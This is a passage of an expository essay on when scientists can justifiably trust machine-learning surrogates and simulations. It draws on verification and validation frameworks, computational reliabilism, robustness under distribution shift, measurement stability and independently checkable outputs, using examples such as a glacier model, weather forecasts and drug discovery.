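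Modest doubts about each premise therefore add up. If each premise independently had a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five held would be only 59%. In practice the premises are linked, since a known equation provides both a check and a solver to fall back on.

The cases described so far suggest that the fourth premise fails most often, though nobody has counted. Its failure is also harder to notice, because a team knows if it has no equation or no solver but may not know that its detector is missing unfamiliar cases. For example, the retrained FourCastNet's forecasts of Hurricane Lee agreed with one another even though they all made the storm too weak. For projections to 2100, the second premise fails instead, because nobody can yet measure the error under conditions that everyone knows will be new.

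### Four domains and 16 recommendations

Jakeman and colleagues give detailed guidance on building such a case. They distinguish four domains (sets of conditions) and use the Humboldt Glacier as a conceptual example, without results. The verification entry below is an illustration.

| Domain | What happens there | For the glacier |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Developers check that the model solves its equations correctly | Simple ice shapes with known solutions |
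| Calibration | They adjust uncertain parameters to fit observations | Recent surface velocities |
| Validation | They compare predictions with other observations | The last decade's movement of the grounding line |
| Application | Users rely on the predictions | Ice lost by 2100 |

The 16 recommendations fall into four groups:

- **Defining the problem.** Developers state the model's purpose and what they already know, describe the four domains, choose the quantities to predict, and justify the model's structure. For the glacier, the main quantity is the total ice lost, so a surrogate that predicts the total well may be good enough even if its map of ice thickness is rough.
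- **Verification.** They test the code on problems with known answers and measure its accuracy on realistic benchmarks. A surrogate for the glacier would have to match the ice-flow solver on cases kept out of training.
- **Validation.** They calibrate the model in a way that keeps track of uncertainty, test it against the requirements of its purpose, and estimate the uncertainty of its predictions. The result for 2100 should be a range of ice loss.
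- **Building credibility over time.** They document the data, the data processing and the choice of training settings. They also measure how sensitive the predictions are to such choices, compare alternative models, explain how the model reaches its predictions, and share the software and workflow.

Verification is harder for a network than for a solver. With many solvers, halving the grid spacing should cut the error to a quarter, and a different rate reveals a mistake in the code. A network's error has no such known rate, so a disappointing result could come from a bug, too little data or poor training.

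The largest gap in the glacier example is between validation and application. A decade of observations has to support a projection over about 75 years, in a warmer climate. A simple calculation involving friction under the ice shows what can go wrong. Glaciologists can infer this friction from surface velocities, but they have to assume how it depends on speed. Suppose the ice slides at 100 metres a year today. Two common laws, one with friction proportional to speed and the other with friction proportional to the cube root of speed, can both fit that velocity exactly.

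| Rise in the force driving the ice | Speed under the first law | Speed under the second law |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 2% | 102 | 106 |
| 20% | 120 | 173 |

If the force rose by 2% during the validation decade, measurement errors could easily hide the difference between 102 and 106, but the choice of law matters a great deal if the force rises by 20% later in the century. A surrogate trained on a solver that uses the first law will reproduce that law, however well its developers verify it. Comparing alternative models is the recommendation most likely to expose the problem, because it shows that the existing data are not enough to tell which law is right.

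The framework cannot close the gap between the domains. Jakeman and colleagues acknowledge that experiments seldom cover all the conditions of use. Following the recommendations mainly ensures that users know which conditions the observations cover and where they are relying on assumptions.

### Trusting a process that is usually right

Even with full documentation, nobody can follow every step by which a large model reaches its answer. Durán and Formanek (2018) consider this problem for computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust*. They argue that a scientist can be justified in believing a result without checking every step, as long as a reliable process produced it. A process is reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs.

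This view, called computational reliabilism, adapts a theory of knowledge by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. In Goldman's example, a good espresso from a reliable machine makes the next cup more likely to be good, while a good espresso from an unreliable machine is only luck.

Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- verification and validation, which they consider among the stronger sources;
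- robustness analysis, which tests whether quite different models give the same result;
- the record of successes and failures of the methods used;
- expert knowledge, which is weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Durán and Formanek require scientists to show that their methods are reliable, which Goldman's theory does not. The evidence that a simulation is reliable therefore needs evidence of its own, and they admit that they cannot say where this chain ends.

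One example of robustness analysis compares two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One followed individual people, and the other divided the population into regions linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the regional model predicted infections in 5% to 10% more of the population. Their agreement is good evidence because the two models differ so much, unlike AI weather models that all learn from the same dataset, ERA5.

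In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and groups the evidence into three types. The first is technical performance, including tests on out-of-distribution data. The second is how well the model fits established scientific concepts and theories. The third is the judgement of the wider community, through debate and replication.

Durán thinks that good performance alone does not justify believing a model's outputs. In a notorious example from 2016, two computer scientists trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people, and reported about 95% accuracy. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original result was not simply overfitting. Durán still denies that anyone was justified in believing the network's classifications. Who counts as a criminal depends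 on laws and social conditions, and no accepted theory connects these to the shape of a face. The high score may also reflect how the researchers collected the photographs, which would be leakage in the broad sense.

### Reliable for whom, and under which conditions

A model can also be reliable in one place but not in another. Durán gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. Its record in American hospitals was not enough to justify relying on it elsewhere, although disagreement with doctors does not prove that the system was wrong.

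*Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, summarises a definition of robustness by Freiesleben and Grote. Under this definition, anyone who calls a model robust has to say what may change, how far it may change, and how much accuracy the model may lose. The range of changes depends on what users can reasonably expect to meet, and the acceptable loss depends on how serious errors would be. "The quadratic is robust" therefore has to be expanded into a claim that anyone can test, such as "the quadratic stays within 0.018 of the truth for k between 1 and 5".

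Grote and colleagues note that the usual statistical guarantees no longer hold under distribution shift, so researchers have to work by trial and error, combining knowledge of the subject with external tests and retraining. This is a problem for computational reliabilism, which relies partly on a field's experts and established standards. Machine learning is changing those standards, and scientists still dispute how to judge the models. Grote and colleagues therefore suspect that the theory may presuppose the understanding it should provide. The objection is strongest in fields with little experience of such models. It is weaker for weather forecasters, who compare their forecasts with observations every day and so already have a standard that does not depend on how a forecast was made.

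Two other criticisms concern the people who use a model and the information they need. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that reliability belongs to the user and the computer together, because the same output can lead one person to a justified belief and another to a mistake. Their example is a rescue robot that maps radiation for the police. The map is designed for radiation from solid objects, so an officer who knows this will distrust it in a contaminated laboratory, while one who doesn't may walk into danger. Most users can't investigate such limits, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. The certifiers would need to know the main design choices and the problems the developers foresee. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, likewise argues that judging reliability requires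 considering features inside the system.

Schmidt and Blatt add that the required success rate should rise with the stakes. Suppose a check costs 1,000 euros and would reveal a wrong prediction before anyone acts on it. If acting on a wrong prediction costs 20,000 euros, the check is worth its price when the chance of error exceeds 5%. If the mistake costs 2 million euros, the threshold falls to 0.05%. A model that is wrong in 1% of cases is good enough to use unchecked when a mistake costs 20,000 euros, but not when it costs 2 million. After a distribution shift, users may not know the chance of error, so they have a reason to pay for the check even if the old error rate was below the threshold.

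### Can a past record vouch for new conditions?

The most serious objection to relying on a model is that its record comes from the past. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that a record of success cannot by itself justify belief in a deep learning model's reliability. The record of deep learning in general doesn't help, because nobody has access to the countless failed attempts. The record of a particular model is more relevant, but it usually comes from test data with the same distribution as the training data. Many networks can do equally well on those data but behave differently in use.

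Even without a shift, a good record can miss rare cases. If one case in 1,000 is of a difficult kind, a random test of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of including none of them. Duede also stresses that many real quantities have fat-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. If one case in 1,000 exceeds a certain high value, the chance that any of the next 1,000 cases exceeds twice that value is about one in three million under a bell curve centred on zero, but 22% if the chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x². A developer who assumes a bell curve when the distribution is fat-tailed will badly underestimate how often cases far beyond the model's record occur.

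Scientists trust many instruments for reasons other than their track record. Duede distinguishes instruments that work through a physical process, such as the expansion of mercury in a thermometer, from those that work through a procedure based on theory, such as simulations. In Duede's view, deep learning models fit neither category, because scientists do not have the same relation to the process inside them. Duede still accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on these models, but concludes that the justification must be of a new kind.

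One reply is that physical simulations also contain tuned parts, such as the friction under the glacier. Both friction laws in the table above had perfect records. No simulation of the climate of 2100 has been tested in that climate either. Durán and Formanek observe that climate science relies more on expert knowledge than on validation, because data are scarce. If a lack of validation were enough to reject a machine-learning projection, most physical projections would have to be rejected too.

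The reply shows that the problem is not unique to machine learning, but it is easier to investigate in the ice model, where scientists know which part they tuned. They can ask whether meltwater will change the friction, or try another friction law and see how much the result changes, while conservation of mass still holds. In a network trained only on data, almost everything is tuned and few parts have a separate physical meaning, so it is much harder to tell which part will fail or to replace it. The difference is one of degree, since a solver with one learned term is closer to the ice model and a simulation with dozens of tuned constants is closer to the network.

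A model's record can support a prediction in new conditions if there is reason to think those conditions resemble the old ones in the respects that matter. Durán and Formanek include this condition in their theory, arguing that a process reliable in one situation is likely to be reliable in a similar one. They also warn against moving a method with a good record into a completely different field. As Grote and colleagues describe it, Buijsman's proposal requires reliability only over a local range of circumstances, which is set by a measure of similarity.

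The remaining task is to choose the right measure of similarity. For the rod, if cases are compared by the product kt, a good record at low k is evidence for some predictions at higher k, but only if no heat escapes through the sides. Choosing the measure depends on knowledge of the physics, so errors in that knowledge can make the measure unreliable.

### Equally accurate models that measure different things

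Scientists increasingly treat a model's output as a measurement, for instance when inferring a quantity from satellite or sensor data. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, argues that models used this way need measurement stability as well as accuracy. Measurement stability means that different models trained for the same task agree wherever the quantity keeps its meaning.

Two imaginary thermometers show why it matters:

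| True temperature | Thermometer A | Thermometer B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 8 °C | 12 °C |
| 30 °C | 32 °C | 28 °C |

Models A and B are both always wrong by 2 °C, so a test of average error cannot distinguish them. But the true difference between the two temperatures is 20 °C, and A gives 24 °C and B gives 16 °C. A scientist studying warming would overestimate it by a fifth with A and underestimate it by a fifth with B.

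Žliobaitė found a similar pattern in real data. Two linear models inferred air temperature from humidity readings and chemical sensors, using partly different sets of sensors. Both were trained on an early period and tested on a later one after a gap. The two models had comparable average errors in both periods, were about equally well calibrated, and were affected to a similar extent by random noise in the inputs. Yet the difference between their predictions varied systematically with the true temperature, and it became pronounced in the later period.

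The experiment shows that the usual tests can miss such a disagreement, but it does not show how common such disagreements are, because it involves only two simple models and one dataset. Žliobaitė also chose the sensors so that the models would rely on different evidence. Both models received absolute and relative humidity, which together determine the temperature through a known formula. The formula is nonlinear, so a linear model can only approximate it, which may explain some of the disagreement. A model that used the formula might have avoided much of the problem.

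Žliobaitė concludes that when two such models disagree systematically, neither output counts as a proper measurement, although both may still be useful predictions. This seems too strict for temperature, because an ordinary thermometer can show which model is closer to the truth. The conclusion is more convincing for quantities that nobody can measure directly.

In both cases, she advises developers to train several acceptable models, plot their disagreement against the quantity of interest, and prefer methods whose models agree, even if those methods are slightly less accurate. Plotting the disagreement differs from using an ensemble's average spread as an error bar, because the average can be modest even when disagreement grows steadily towards one end of the range.

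### Trusting a model and trusting a checked output

These problems matter much less when someone can check the output itself. Duede notes that a model's opacity becomes irrelevant if scientists can verify its outputs independently. A mathematical proof is the clearest case. When an AI system finds a proof and a proof-checking program confirms every step, nobody needs to assume anything about how the system generalises, even if the problem is unlike anything in its training data and the system has failed at many similar ones. Readers have to trust only the checker and the translation of the theorem into its formal language.

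Users of an unchecked forecast, by contrast, can judge it only by the model and its record. Most scientific outputs lie between these two cases.

| Output | Available check | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A formal proof | A program checks every step | The checker and the formal statement of the theorem |
| A solution of a known equation | The residual, sometimes with an error bound | The equation, its inputs and any constants in the bound |
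| A list of promising compounds | Experiments on the compounds at the top | The experiments, and the model's judgement about the compounds nobody tests |
| Next week's weather | Observations, but only afterwards | The model, for as long as the decision cannot wait |
| The glacier's ice loss by 2100 | None before most of the decisions | The model and the assumed future climate |

A dependable check also lowers the accuracy the model needs. Suppose only 1 in 100 of its proposals is right. Users with a check need about 100 attempts on average to get a correct answer, which may be practical. Users without one cannot tell which proposal is right, so 99 of every 100 answers they accept are wrong. If a distribution shift lowers the success rate from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, users with a check need about ten times as many attempts to get a correct answer, while the share of wrong answers accepted by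 users without one rises from 90% to 99%.

Drug discovery uses the same division of labour. Durán describes how researchers used BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data and publications, to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Doctors can test such a suggestion without first deciding whether the system is reliable, because a clinical trial can show whether the drug helps. The result does not show whether the system's next suggestion would work, so each suggestion needs its own trial. Testing the system's suggestions also does not reveal effective drugs that it overlooked.

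Forecasts can be checked against later observations, but rare events take much longer to check than common ones. If a model forecasts tomorrow's temperature at 1,000 weather stations, its forecasts can be compared with 365,000 observations in a year, although many of these are closely related. A fault that affects ordinary days will soon show up. A storm that occurs about once in 154 years, like the estimate for Dubai, would probably not occur in the same region within a decade, so the model's forecasts of such storms would remain untested. Users can therefore soon have grounds to trust the model for daily forecasts, but people who have to prepare for unprecedented storms still need another reason to rely on it.
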